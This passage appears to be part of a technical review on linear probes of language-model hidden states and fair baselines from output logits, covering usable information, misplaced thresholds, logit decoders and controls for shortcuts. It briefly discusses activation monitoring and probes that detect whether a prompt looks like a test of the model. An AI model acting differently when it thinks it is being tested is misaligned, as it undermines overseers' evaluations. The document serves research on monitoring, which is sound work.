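Most probes read a middle layer instead of the last one. On the fully trained Pythia-1.4B, a probe on the final layer identified the right job in about 38% of trials with six pairs, and Ravulapalli and Chadha report that a probe on the best layer did about 32 percentage points better. They warn that this gap doesn't show that information is lost in the later layers. Those layers may have removed some of it from that position, or left it there in a form that a linear probe can't use.

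Ordinary entropy can't describe the second possibility, because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of the probabilities. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace this reader with a limited one. They choose a family V of allowed predictors, such as all logistic regression classifiers, and define

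H_V(Z | X) = the lowest average of −log f[X](Z) for any f in V

I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z | nothing) − H_V(Z | X)

Here f[X](Z) is the probability that predictor f gives to the true state after seeing X. The second line is the *usable information*, which is how much X lowers the best achievable loss compared with a predictor that sees no input. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information.

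Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which illustrates the same point as Alain and Bengio's printout of a photograph's bytes. The encrypted text contains all the information in the original, but an ordinary reader can use almost none of it until someone decrypts it. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this increase in usable information doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because decryption only makes existing information easier to use.

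Usable information can also fall or rise from one layer to the next. Suppose a middle layer contains two numbers, m and t, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the task state is m. A linear probe reads m directly and gets the full bit. If the last layer instead contains m × t and t, m can still be recovered by multiplying the two numbers. But a linear probe can't multiply, as the example of black and white discs in Othello showed, so it gets 0 bits of usable information. If another layer followed and did the multiplication, a linear probe could read the task state again.

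With unlimited training data, the best linear classifier on the final hidden state is at least as good as any linear classifier on the candidate logits. The logits are weighted sums of the hidden state, so every linear classifier on the logits is also a linear classifier on the hidden state. With few training examples, the logits can still give better results, because 25 inputs are easier to learn from than 2,048, and in one of Ravulapalli and Chadha's comparisons the logit decoder did better.

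Usable information is also fairly easy to estimate. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) notes that this takes only two trained models, one given the input and one not. For a probe, we compare its loss on new trials with the loss of a predictor that always gives the overall frequency of each state. Xu and colleagues show that the error of such an estimate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and is larger for more flexible families of predictors.

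### Threshold, direction or absence

Villuri and colleagues turn these ideas into a diagnosis for YES-or-NO questions where the model's answers are no better than chance. The YES-minus-NO margin is

m = u · h

where u is the output matrix's row for YES minus its row for NO. The model therefore reads the hidden state along a single direction, u, and answers YES if the result is above zero. A model can fail at this in three ways, which a made-up hidden state with three numbers, (a, b, 1), can illustrate. Let a be +1 for a valid conclusion and −1 for an invalid one, and let b vary for unrelated reasons.

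With u = (1, 0, 4), the margin is 5 for valid conclusions and 3 for invalid ones. It ranks every valid conclusion above every invalid one, but the model always answers YES because the threshold is in the wrong place. With u = (0, 1, 0), the readout direction is misaligned, so the margin equals b and is unrelated to validity, although a probe can still read a. If a doesn't depend on validity, the state is absent and no choice of u helps.

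| Diagnosis | AUROC of the answer | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What could repair the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced threshold | About 0.5 | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Misaligned readout direction | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | High | A method that reads the hidden state |
| Absent state | About 0.5 | Low | Low, about the same as the margin | Neither of these |

Real models can have more than one of these problems at once. Qwen3-0.6B, which answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, mainly had a misplaced threshold. Villuri and colleagues also found that valid and invalid conclusions were on average 1.72 standard deviations apart along the model's own direction and 2.28 along a probe's, so its alignment was imperfect too. For the 4B model, both distances were 3.74. The ant on the grid provides an example of absence. On paths of four to six moves, the 0.6B model's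 margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe reached only 0.58.

One result doesn't fit the scheme. When Villuri and colleagues told the 4B model to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.03 for one order of the options, meaning that the margin ranked nearly every pair in the wrong order. Moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50%, but reversing the margin's sign would give an AUROC of 0.97, so the logits did contain the verdict.

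The margin also contains less information than the candidate logits, since it keeps only the difference between them. If the logits for YES and NO were (3, 2) for valid conclusions and (2, 1) for invalid ones, the margin would always be 1 and its AUROC would be 0.5, but either logit alone would still distinguish valid from invalid conclusions. If a probe predicts the state well and the margin doesn't, this therefore suggests that the margin's direction is misaligned with the state. Showing that the logits lack the state requires a classifier trained on the two logits as separate inputs.

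With three or more possible answers, there is no single margin, and misplaced thresholds become easy to mistake for misalignment. In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B logic problems with the answers true, false and unknown. At the position where the answer should begin, a probe was right 97.2% of the time, while the label with the highest logit was right 57.3% of the time. They conclude that the output matrix is not aligned with the direction that encodes the answer. But they compare the probe only with the highest-scoring label, and the counterexample shows that this label can be wrong even when the logits contain all the information needed to identify the right answer.

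A correction by Yan and colleagues suggests that thresholds were part of the problem. They scored each answer by the log-probability of its whole string, including a closing tag, and on a test set with unfamiliar vocabulary the model chose "unknown" in 999 of 1,000 cases. In one problem whose correct answer was "true", the scores were −5.89 for "true", −6.18 for "false" and −3.49 for "unknown". They then added one constant to every score for "true" and another to every score for "false", chosen without labels so that the three answers came out about equally often. The constants were +3.25 and +1.55, which raised the score for "true" in that problem to −2.64, the highest of the three. Accuracy on the test set rose from 33.3% to 60.2%, compared with 83.0% for the probe. Misalignment could explain the remaining gap, but adding two constants also doesn't extract all the information in the three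 scores. The string scores also depend on hidden states at later positions, so the inequality for R and S doesn't strictly apply to them.

The hardest diagnosis to establish is that the state is absent, because the evidence is a failed probe. The state may be there in a form the probe can't use, like m in the example with two layers, and it may still affect the output. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, three methods of decoding the answer, including a two-layer probe, all failed, but adding a vector to the activations still steered the output towards the task.

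## What is a fair baseline from the output logits?

A fair baseline uses the same labelled data for the logits as for the probe. Researchers fit a probe on hundreds of labelled trials of one task, while the model's answer usually comes from a single prompt with no examples. If the probe does better, the reason may be its training rather than its access to activations.

### Why the model's own answer is a weak rival

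For a YES-or-NO question, the model answers YES if u · h is above zero, where u is again the output matrix's row for YES minus its row for NO. A linear probe on the final hidden state predicts YES if w · h + b is above zero. As He and colleagues note for their own classifiers, both methods read the hidden state along one direction, but only the probe's direction comes from labelled examples of the task. The researcher also uses the labels to set the probe's cut-off and choose which layer to read, while the model's only information about the task is the wording of the prompt.

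A baseline from the logits can have some of this help or all of it:

| Baseline | What it reads | What the researcher fits | Labelled trials for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | The written reply | Nothing | None |
| Forced choice | The highest candidate logit | Nothing | None |
| AUROC of the margin | The order of the margins | Nothing | None |
| Content-free calibration | The margins, and the margin on a placeholder | One number | None |
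| Median-centring | The margins | One number | None, only the share of true items |
| Fitted threshold | The margins | One number | Some |
| Entropy | How evenly the probability is spread | Nothing, or a small classifier | None, or as many as the probe |
| Repeated sampling | How often each answer appears | Nothing | None |
| Logit decoder | All candidate logits together | A classifier | As many as the probe |

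### Six statements

Suppose a model judges six statements, three true and three false. Its YES logit minus its NO logit is 4.1, 3.6 and 2.7 for the true statements, and 3.0, 1.9 and 1.2 for the false ones. All six margins are positive, so a forced choice between YES and NO gives YES every time and is 50% accurate. Free-text answers can score lower if some contain neither word.

The three true and three false statements form nine true-false pairs. The true statement has the higher margin in every pair except one, where it has 2.7 and the false statement has 3.0, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A threshold of 2.3 instead of zero correctly classifies all the true statements and two of the false ones, which is 5 of 6. No threshold classifies all six correctly, because of the misordered pair.

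I chose the threshold of 2.3 here by looking at the answers, which would be cheating in an experiment. The researcher should set the threshold using the same training trials as the probe, then apply it unchanged to the test trials.

Someone who has no labels but knows that half the statements are true can put the threshold at the median margin. Here the median is 2.85, which classifies only 4 of 6 statements correctly, but the median is a rough guide with so few statements. *Content-free calibration* requires neither labels nor the proportion of true statements. The researcher replaces the statement with a placeholder such as "N/A" and treats the resulting margin as the model's general bias towards YES. If the placeholder's margin were 2.5, subtracting it from each statement's margin would give 5 of 6 correct. If it were 4.5, every answer would become NO and accuracy would return to 50%.

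### Entropy and repeated sampling

The *entropy* of the model's answer is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the possible answers. It is low when the model strongly favours one answer. With only YES and NO to choose from, a margin of 4.1 gives 0.12 bits and a margin of 1.2 gives 0.78 bits. A margin of −4.1 also gives 0.12 bits, so entropy can't tell a confident YES from a confident NO. That makes it a poor way to read whether a door is open, but a natural rival for a probe that predicts whether the model's answer is reliable.

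Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, tested it in that role. They wrote groups of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. They counted a group as sensitive if changing the detail lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5 nats, which divides its probability by about 1.65 or more. Half of the 140 groups were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

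A probe on layer 18 predicted which groups were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier trained on the same labels using only the entropy of the next-token probabilities reached 0.727. Mishra and colleagues resampled the groups 10,000 times and compared the two scores on each sample. They concluded that the two predictors performed about equally well, though a comparison of 135 groups could easily miss a real gap of a few points. A language model acting as an untrained judge scored 0.480, so the probe would have seemed to lead by 28 points if that judge had been the only baseline.

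Repeated sampling is an option when a company doesn't return log-probabilities. The share of YES among many replies estimates the probability of YES, but only coarsely. Margins of 2.7 and 3.0 correspond to YES probabilities of 93.7% and 95.3%, and it would take about 1,700 replies per statement to make that gap twice its sampling error. For a margin of 10, NO would appear about once in 22,000 replies. Sampling is therefore weakest when the model leans heavily towards one answer, which is when the margin is most useful. If the model reasons before each reply, sampling also measures the effect of that reasoning, which a probe on the original prompt doesn't benefit from.

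### The logit decoder

A logit decoder, the classifier trained only on the candidate logits, has far fewer parameters than a probe. For Omar's job, it has 650 (25 × 25 weights plus 25 constants), while the probe on Pythia-1.4B has 51,225.

Ravulapalli and Chadha standardised both kinds of input using the training trials. They tuned each classifier's weight penalty on separate trials with a different prompt wording, then compared the two classifiers' log loss trial by trial on test trials with a third wording. Tuning the penalty for each classifier matters because a setting that suits 2,048 inputs may be a bad one for 25.

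The decoder also needs the same tokens in the same order in every trial, and the 40 highest logits would belong to different tokens each time. Fedzechkina and colleagues instead used a fixed list of the tokens whose logits reached the highest values anywhere in the training data. When they simulated access to only the top 20 scores, their classifiers beat chance with as few as 100 queries, and accuracy began to level off at around 5,000. A logit decoder trained on 200 examples may therefore recover much less information than the logits contain.

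Comparing a probe with a good decoder doesn't show whether the probe adds information, since both may rely on the same cues. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) recommends reporting results for the output baseline, the hidden states alone, and the two combined, along with the gain from adding hidden states to the baseline. In one of its tests, that gain shrank when the baseline also included the full text of the response. If the baseline is already close to perfect, the gain will be small whatever the hidden states contain.

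### One threshold on 1,200 logic trials

Villuri and colleagues tried several of these baselines on the 1,200 YES-or-NO conclusions described earlier. They started with 30 logical arguments of 8 to 16 steps, each written out for 20 subject areas, giving 600 texts.

Each text appears once with its true conclusion and once with a *foil*, a false conclusion that differs from the true one by a single edit. In 527 foils, the edit reverses a statement, for example by adding a "not". In another 46, it replaces part of the conclusion with something else from the premises. In the remaining 27, it exchanges parts between the two halves of the sentence. For example, "the application builds and the module passes its tests" becomes "the module builds and the application passes its tests".

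Because each argument appears in 20 versions, a random split would put near-copies of the test trials into the training data. Villuri and colleagues instead trained the probe on 29 arguments, tested it on the 30th, and repeated this until they had tested all 30. Each time, they also chose the probe's layer and the margin's threshold without using the test argument.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
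|---|---|---|---|
| Free text, accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Forced choice, accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Margin with fitted threshold, accuracy | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| Margin, AUROC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUROC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 0.6B model answered YES to every conclusion and to all 503 additional foils that Villuri and colleagues made with fixed rules. The probe on the same model was right 89.8% of the time, almost 40 percentage points more often than the model's answers. A single threshold closed 31 points of that gap. The threshold averaged 2.93 and hardly changed from one round to the next.

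The threshold could be set without labels. Median-centring, which uses only the fact that half the conclusions are valid, also gave 81.0%, and it gave 94.7% on the 8B model. Content-free calibration failed, with 55.9% accuracy on the 0.6B model. Its estimate of the offset varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder, so the model's bias towards YES on real conclusions differed from its bias on empty ones.

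For the larger models, the threshold had little to correct. The 4B model's margins were already well centred. On the 8B model, reading the margin avoids the replies that contained neither YES nor NO, but so does the plain forced choice.

The probe's remaining lead in AUROC is 0.076 on the smallest model, 0.010 on the 4B and 0.008 on the 8B. The last two leads are barely distinguishable from zero. They may still matter in individual cases, since the probe was right on 63.4% of the 82 trials the 4B model got wrong, compared with 50% expected by chance.

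A classifier trained on many logits is a stronger baseline than the margin and might close part of the gap, so even this lead may reflect information that the logits also contain. I would treat 0.076 as the most that access to activations added for the smallest model on this task, at least with a linear probe.

The arguments are synthetic and in English, and the models have at most 8 billion parameters. Some foils sound implausible even without the premises, which helps both the probe and the margin.

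### How the threshold moves with the prompt

A threshold fitted for one prompt may not suit another. Villuri and colleagues tested 120 combinations of five models, three phrasings of the question, four sets of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations where the labels were meaningful words, accuracy was lower when the average margin was further from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Accuracy was near chance when the average was more than about two standard deviations from zero.

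Part of this follows from how accuracy is defined, since it must be 50% when half the conclusions are valid and every margin is on the same side of zero. But the ranking changed much less than the answers did. Within each model, accuracy varied two to eight times as much as the margin's AUROC. After Villuri and colleagues corrected the threshold for each prompt, the standard deviation of the 4B model's accuracy fell from 10.7 to 2.2 percentage points.

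On the 0.6B model, a threshold carried over from one phrasing to another was 77% to 83% accurate if the two phrasings had similar offsets and 63% to 75% accurate if the offsets differed by two standard deviations. A fair comparison therefore needs a new threshold for each prompt, just as a probe may need refitting.

Worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the threshold. Adding four examples moved the 0.6B model's average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised its accuracy from 50% to 81.9%. The AUROC hardly changed, rising from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples also reordered the margins, with a rank correlation of 0.79 between the margins before and after, where a uniform shift would give 1. But most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from the shift.

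When the model could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, it reached 90.2%, about the same as the probe on the original prompt. Reasoning can outperform any threshold on the output logits because the model does more computation before it answers.

The 0.6B model leaned towards YES even before the later training that makes models agreeable, so this training doesn't fully explain the leaning. Before that training, its average margin was 2.6 standard deviations above zero, in a slightly different prompt format. The 4B model's average margin was close to zero at the same stage.

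### When one threshold is not enough

In the other 30 combinations, the labels were arbitrary letters, and some of the larger models ranked the conclusions backwards. The 4B model's AUROC of 0.03, mentioned earlier, comes from one of these prompts. A logit decoder can correct a reversed ranking by giving the margin a negative weight, which is a good reason to train one before claiming that the logits lack information.

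The ant on the grid is a harder test, because the wording of a candidate can't give the answer away. Each false endpoint is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so true and false candidates have exactly the same distribution. A probe that saw only the candidate scored 0.500. The results for Qwen3-0.6B, which again answered YES to everything, were:

| Length of path | Margin, AUROC | Probe, AUROC |
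|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 moves | 0.587 | 0.704 |
| 4 to 6 moves | 0.538 | 0.581 |

On the short paths, the probe leads by about 0.12, more than it did on any of the logic trials. A threshold on the margin can't achieve much here because the margin barely ranks the candidates. The probe is also unlikely to be doing the arithmetic. Even if the hidden state listed every move separately, a weighted sum couldn't check whether the moves add up to the candidate. So reading activations looks to have a real but modest advantage over at least the margin.

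On the long paths, little of the task state could be read from either the probe or the output logits, even though the probe had 1,600 trials. The larger Qwen3-1.7B did better on the ant task, where the threshold again mattered. Its answers were right 52.5% of the time, its margin had an AUROC of 0.799, and fitting a threshold to that margin raised accuracy to 70.9%.

### Answers of several tokens

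Many answers are longer than one token, and researchers often score them by adding up the log-probabilities of all their tokens. An earlier section described how this made Qwen3.5-9B answer "unknown" to almost every logic problem, and how two constants recovered much of its accuracy. Yan and colleagues choose the constants c with this rule:

answer = the y with the highest s(y) + c(y)

c = the constants that minimise Σ (q(y) − π(y))²

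Here s(y) is the score of answer y, q(y) is the share of problems for which the corrected model gives that answer, and π(y) is the share the researcher expects. With three equally common answers, each π(y) is one third. One of the constants is fixed at zero. This method extends median-centring from two answers to three.

They fitted the constants on problems without labels and tested them on other problems:

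| Test problems | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial logic, unfamiliar wording | Qwen3.5-2B | 33.3% | 38.1% |
| Artificial logic, unfamiliar wording | Qwen3.5-4B | 33.3% | 57.0% |
| Artificial logic, unfamiliar wording | Qwen3.5-9B | 33.3% | 60.2% |
| ProofWriter, rule puzzles in English | Qwen3.5-4B | 33.3% | 65.3% |
| ProofWriter, rule puzzles in English | Qwen3.5-9B | 33.4% | 67.8% |
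| ANLI, sentence pairs written to fool models | Qwen3.5-4B | 47.8% | 57.1% |
| FOLIO, problems in formal logic | Qwen3.5-4B | 33.5% | 56.5% |
| FOLIO, problems in formal logic | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.8% | 63.8% |

With only 25 unlabelled problems, the 9B model averaged 58.0% on the artificial logic test, nearly as high as the 60.2% it averaged with 1,000.

A model that gave the three answers equally often, but without regard to the problem, would be right about a third of the time. To test whether the corrected answers did better than this, Yan and colleagues shuffled them among the problems. They used the ProofWriter problems that a simple word-counting classifier had got wrong, where word overlap couldn't help. The 9B model's corrected answers were 30.5 percentage points more accurate before shuffling than after.

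The correction doesn't always help. Pythia-12B fell from 34.3% to 33.5% on ProofWriter, and the 9B model, already at 63.8% on ANLI, gained nothing. The method also requires knowing how common each answer is. All the test sets were balanced, but in practice the proportions may be unknown.

Scoring whole strings caused much of the output baseline's low accuracy. On the artificial logic test, taking the highest of the three label logits at the position where the answer begins gave the 9B model 57.4% accuracy without any correction, close to the 60.2% from corrected string scores. Both are far below the probe's 83.0%, but the probes could learn from up to 2,000 labelled problems, while the correction constants were set without labels. A logit decoder trained on the same labelled problems would be a fairer baseline.

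### Asking the model about the state

The baselines so far work when the model is about to give the task state as its answer. An agent halfway through a job may instead be about to write a command or a file name, and then no token's logit obviously indicates, for example, whether an earlier test passed. The researcher can still add a question about the test to the prompt and read the logits of the reply.

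*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compares this baseline with probes on a version of GPT-4o. The model read a passage and answered a question about it, such as whether it contained violence. The baseline was the AUROC of the Yes-minus-No margin. Other tasks were to judge whether the model's own answers to obscure factual questions were correct and whether film reviews were positive. Most of these labels describe a finished text rather than a state that changes during a task, so the results may not fully carry over to task state.

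One of their probes read the last token of the passage without any question. Another method, *prompted probing*, adds the question and trains a probe on the hidden state at the end of it. The prompted probe and the margin use the same run of the model, so they differ only in whether they read the hidden state or the output logits.

With few labelled examples, asking the model was a strong baseline. The probes outperformed it as the training set grew, and prompted probing needed the fewest examples to do so. On the factual questions, every kind of probe was substantially better than asking once it had enough data. But those questions come from SimpleQA, which OpenAI built to be hard for GPT-4o, so asking the model may work unusually poorly there.

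Tillman and Mossing also trained a classifier on the prompted probe's score and the margin together. It did about as well as the better of the two alone, so the margin added little information beyond the probe's score.

Worked examples in the prompt didn't help in Tillman and Mossing's tests, and they made results worse for harassment and violence. Tillman and Mossing measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, so their finding need not contradict that of Villuri and colleagues. In the logic trials, four examples also barely changed the AUROC.

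Asking a question takes extra compute because the model has to process the passage again with the question, while a probe without a question can reuse activations from the original run. Putting the question at the end reduces the extra compute when there are several questions, since they can all share the same processing of the passage. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question at the end worked almost as well as also mentioning the topic at the start.

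Asking the model a question also changes what the researcher is measuring. Once asked whether the test passed, the model can work out the answer from the text, even if it wasn't keeping track of it before. That may be fine for a monitor, but a claim about what the model tracked during the task requires a reading from the original run.

Tillman and Mossing's asking baseline was probably weaker than it could have been, because they put little effort into wording their questions and didn't let the model reason before it answered. They also note informally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

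## How is a probe shown to read the task state and not a shortcut?

A probe can beat every logit baseline without reading the task state. It may rely on a shortcut, such as the length of the prompt, a "not" in the conclusion or the dataset a problem came from. To rule out a shortcut, a researcher has to think of it and build a control, usually a second measurement in which only the shortcut could produce a good score. Each control covers only one or two shortcuts, so a probe that passes one control may still fail another.

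### Memorised labels

Hewitt and Liang call their test with random labels, described earlier, a *control task*. They use it to calculate the *selectivity* of a probe:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control labels

In the part-of-speech test, the linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 points and the small neural network only 4.5.

Ranking two sets of hidden states by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. Probes tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to recognise from the first layer, which would help with tagging even if that layer contained less grammatical information. A comparison of hidden states with logits could be misleading in the same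 way.

A control task is useful only if it tests a shortcut the probe could take on the real task. In the trial about Omar, a researcher could assign each of the 47 nouns a fixed random job and train a probe on those labels. The probe might do well, since the name has only just appeared in the prompt. But the real task pairs names and jobs anew in every trial, so memorizing a job for each name wouldn't help there, and a high control score would be no reason to doubt the probe's score on the real task.

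*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses controls to test for a likely shortcut, which is reading a state's position in the chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether a hidden state copied from the chain will correct the direct answer. Copies from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do better than chance from position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which leaves only each position's success rate to learn. A probe that clearly beats the second control can separate successes from failures at the same position.

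*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control gives it the same tag everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity for two properties of sentence structure at every training snapshot of two Pythia models. The control labels depended only on the word, which a linear probe reads easily, while the real labels depended on the rest of the sentence. Selectivity still rose during training, so a negative value doesn't show that the property is absent. It is safer to report both the real-task and control scores than only their difference.

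Many papers use a simpler control that tests something different: they shuffle the labels among the training examples. After shuffling, no rule carries over from the training trials to new ones, so even a very powerful probe should do no better than guessing from how common each label is. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applied this control to three tasks with a changing state: whether a running count is odd or even, the nesting of brackets, and the order of three objects after a series of rearrangements. The control probes stayed within 0.3 percentage points of that baseline, while the probes trained on the true labels reached 94% to 100%, so luck or a faulty evaluation is unlikely to explain the result. But a probe that had itself learned to work out whether the count is odd or even, from inputs stored in the hidden state, would also pass this test.

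Another check keeps the real labels and replaces the hidden states with random noise. Any score above the baseline must come from a flaw in the evaluation, such as picking the best of many probes on the test trials. A random projection is a different control. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) multiplies each hidden state by a random matrix that reduces it to 64 numbers. Those numbers still carry part of the original information, so a good score on them doesn't indicate a flaw in the evaluation.

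### Near-copies and lucky layers

A probe can also score well because its test trials overlap with its training trials, so Villuri and colleagues held out whole arguments in the logic trials. The probe on Qwen3-0.6B still had an AUROC of at least 0.90 on each of the 30 arguments.

Near-copies also make results look more certain than they are. The 1,200 trials include 40 for each argument, which are not independent of each other. Villuri and colleagues therefore calculated margins of error by resampling whole arguments, which gave a range of 0.950 to 0.976 around the probe's AUROC of 0.964.

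Choosing a layer by its test accuracy can also leak information about the test trials. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on each of 24 layers, and every probe guesses at random on 200 YES-or-NO trials. Each probe's accuracy would typically fall within about 3.5 points of 50%. If the probes' errors were independent, the best of the 24 would average about 57%, and reporting only that layer would make guessing look like a real result. Layers in a real model resemble one another, so their probes' errors tend to be similar and the effect is usually smaller.

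The method of choosing a layer made little difference for Villuri and colleagues. They chose layer 18 in all 30 rounds on the 0.6B model, and choosing the layer without the held-out argument changed the AUROC by at most 0.001. The choice was less stable for Ravulapalli and colleagues, differing between random seeds in 10 of 16 models. In their later paper, Ravulapalli and Chadha dropped one of their earlier plots because they had chosen its layer by test accuracy. They also warn that nobody can check how they chose the layer for their OLMo-2 results, because the code that produced those results is missing from the release.

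### What the text gives away

Even with a clean split, the label may be predictable from cues in the text. Villuri and colleagues first measured how well they could predict validity without the language model under study. Word overlap between conclusion and premises gave an AUROC of 0.759. A separate text encoder, which turns a text into 768 numbers, gave 0.642. Both are well below the probe's 0.964. But a language model can pick up cues that a word count or a small encoder misses, so these baselines set only a lower limit on how well such cues predict the label.

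A stricter control uses the same language model and takes away the part of the prompt that the task depends on. Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, or replaced them with premises from another text, and trained new probes on the resulting hidden states:

| What the model read | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|
| The right premises and the conclusion | 0.962 |
| Premises from another text and the conclusion | 0.828 |
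| The conclusion only | 0.817 |

Nobody can check whether a conclusion follows from premises they haven't seen, so the score of 0.817 must come from the conclusion itself. Many of the false conclusions sound odd. The conclusion alone gave an AUROC of 0.933 when the false version negated the true one.

The best evidence that the probe reads more than plausibility comes from *role swaps*, which exchange who does what, as in "the client calls the server" and "the server calls the client". Both versions use the same words and are about equally plausible. The probe's AUROC on role swaps was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. However, the test set had only 46 role swaps, so the claim that the hidden state carries a logical verdict rests on far fewer trials than the headline figure of 1,200 suggests.

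Villuri and colleagues also point out that the probe's AUROC was at most 0.60 through layer 4 and reached 0.95 by layer 16, which they interpret as a sign of computation. The network does have to do some computation before the verdict becomes readable at that position. But judging whether a sentence sounds plausible also takes computation, so this pattern can't show whether the probe is reading logic or plausibility.

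It is better to design the task so that the shortcut doesn't work, as in the test with the ant on a grid, where the endpoint alone doesn't reveal the answer. *Before the Choice* (2026) uses pairs of small worlds in which one of two states leads to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the second world of each pair reverses their roles. A probe that relies on a fixed feature of a state gives the same answer in both worlds, so it gets one of them wrong. Ravulapalli and colleagues use a similar control in the task with Omar, changing only the name in the question, which the next section describes.

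### When the model writes the answer

In many studies of whether a model is right, the model writes its own answer, and researchers then have much less control over the text. Villuri and colleagues tested this setting by asking models to write the conclusion of an argument instead of judging one. They then tried to predict which conclusions were correct, either from the hidden states or from ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, its format and how complete it was. The AUROCs when they applied these predictors to new kinds of problems were:

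| How they labelled the answers | Ten visible features | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Two language models as judges, strict standard, 4B model | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Two language models as judges, lenient standard, 4B model | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Combining both sets of inputs did not improve the result, because the models mostly failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which is visible in the output without looking inside the network. If the probe had been compared only with chance, its AUROC of more than 0.8 would have seemed impressive.

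The labels caused a second problem. A keyword rule counts an answer as correct if it shares enough words with the reference answer. Longer answers tend to share more words, so the label partly reflects length, which a probe can easily read from a hidden state. Testing on new problems does not remove this artefact, because long answers match more keywords there too. Two judges labelled the answers independently and agreed on at least 99% of them. With their labels, the share of strictly correct answers was 5.5%, compared with 15.7% under the keyword rule.

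Villuri and colleagues argue that this design can't show that hidden states contain anything beyond the visible text when a model writes freely. They don't conclude that hidden states contain nothing more. A forced choice between YES and NO avoids the problem because every answer has the same length and format. Where free text is unavoidable, the probe and the logits should be compared with a classifier on simple features of that text and with simple measures of difficulty. The difficulty measures matter for the long agent runs in a later section.

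### Format and wording

Some shortcuts come from how researchers build a dataset. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems from each of three benchmarks. They labelled one benchmark deductive, one inductive and one abductive (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

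Every deductive problem came from the same benchmark, so the labels "deductive" and "from that benchmark" applied to the same problems, and no probe could distinguish them. The benchmarks also differed in vocabulary, and the abductive benchmark had two answer options while the others had four. A dataset about doors would have the same flaw if the door was open in every story from one game and closed in every story from another.

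Sahoo and colleagues tried to remove the influence of format. They predicted each hidden state from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response, then subtracted the prediction. A probe on what remained was right 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. They conclude that format explains the entire result.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose one number in the hidden state marked the type of reasoning perfectly, with 1 for deductive problems, 2 for inductive and 3 for abductive. The benchmark would predict this number exactly, so the subtraction would leave zero everywhere and the probe would fall to chance, even though the hidden state did encode the type of reasoning. The paper acknowledges that its method may remove genuine information, and it leaves a test that subtracts only the effects of option count and length for future work.

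Another of the experiment's checks seems to have failed. A classifier that saw only the number of options scored 33.3%, but it should have reached 66.7% by getting all the abductive problems and half of the rest right. The experiment still shows that a perfect probe score can't be interpreted when each label comes from its own source. Including every label in every source fixes this, as Villuri and colleagues did by giving each set of premises one true and one false conclusion.

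The wording of the prompts can matter just as much. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined probes that detect whether a prompt looks like a test of the model. Each probe is the average hidden state for prompts that announce a test, minus the average for prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël paired each of six test wordings with each of six ordinary-use wordings to make 36 probes, all with the same task text, and asked whether larger models were better at telling tests from ordinary use.

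Whether probe scores rose or fell with model size depended on the wording. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and probe score was +0.94 for one pair of wordings and −0.82 for another that differed only in how it described ordinary use. Of the 36 probes, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Four models are very few for a correlation, but the trend for a given wording was similar on two separate halves of the test items.

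The probes' directions also differed when their wordings did. Probes with different wordings had an average cosine of 0.37, where 1 means identical directions and 0 unrelated ones, while two probes with the same wordings but different items had a cosine of 0.9995. Part of the published scores for such probes may come from format alone, because the usual test set contrasts synthetic multiple-choice questions with real user requests. Noël found that a direction with no information about testing still reproduced a substantial fraction of each score.

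Classifiers fitted to labelled task states may be less sensitive than these probes, which are differences between averages. Still, a task-state probe tested with only one prompt could have the same weakness.

### Probable and improbable sentences

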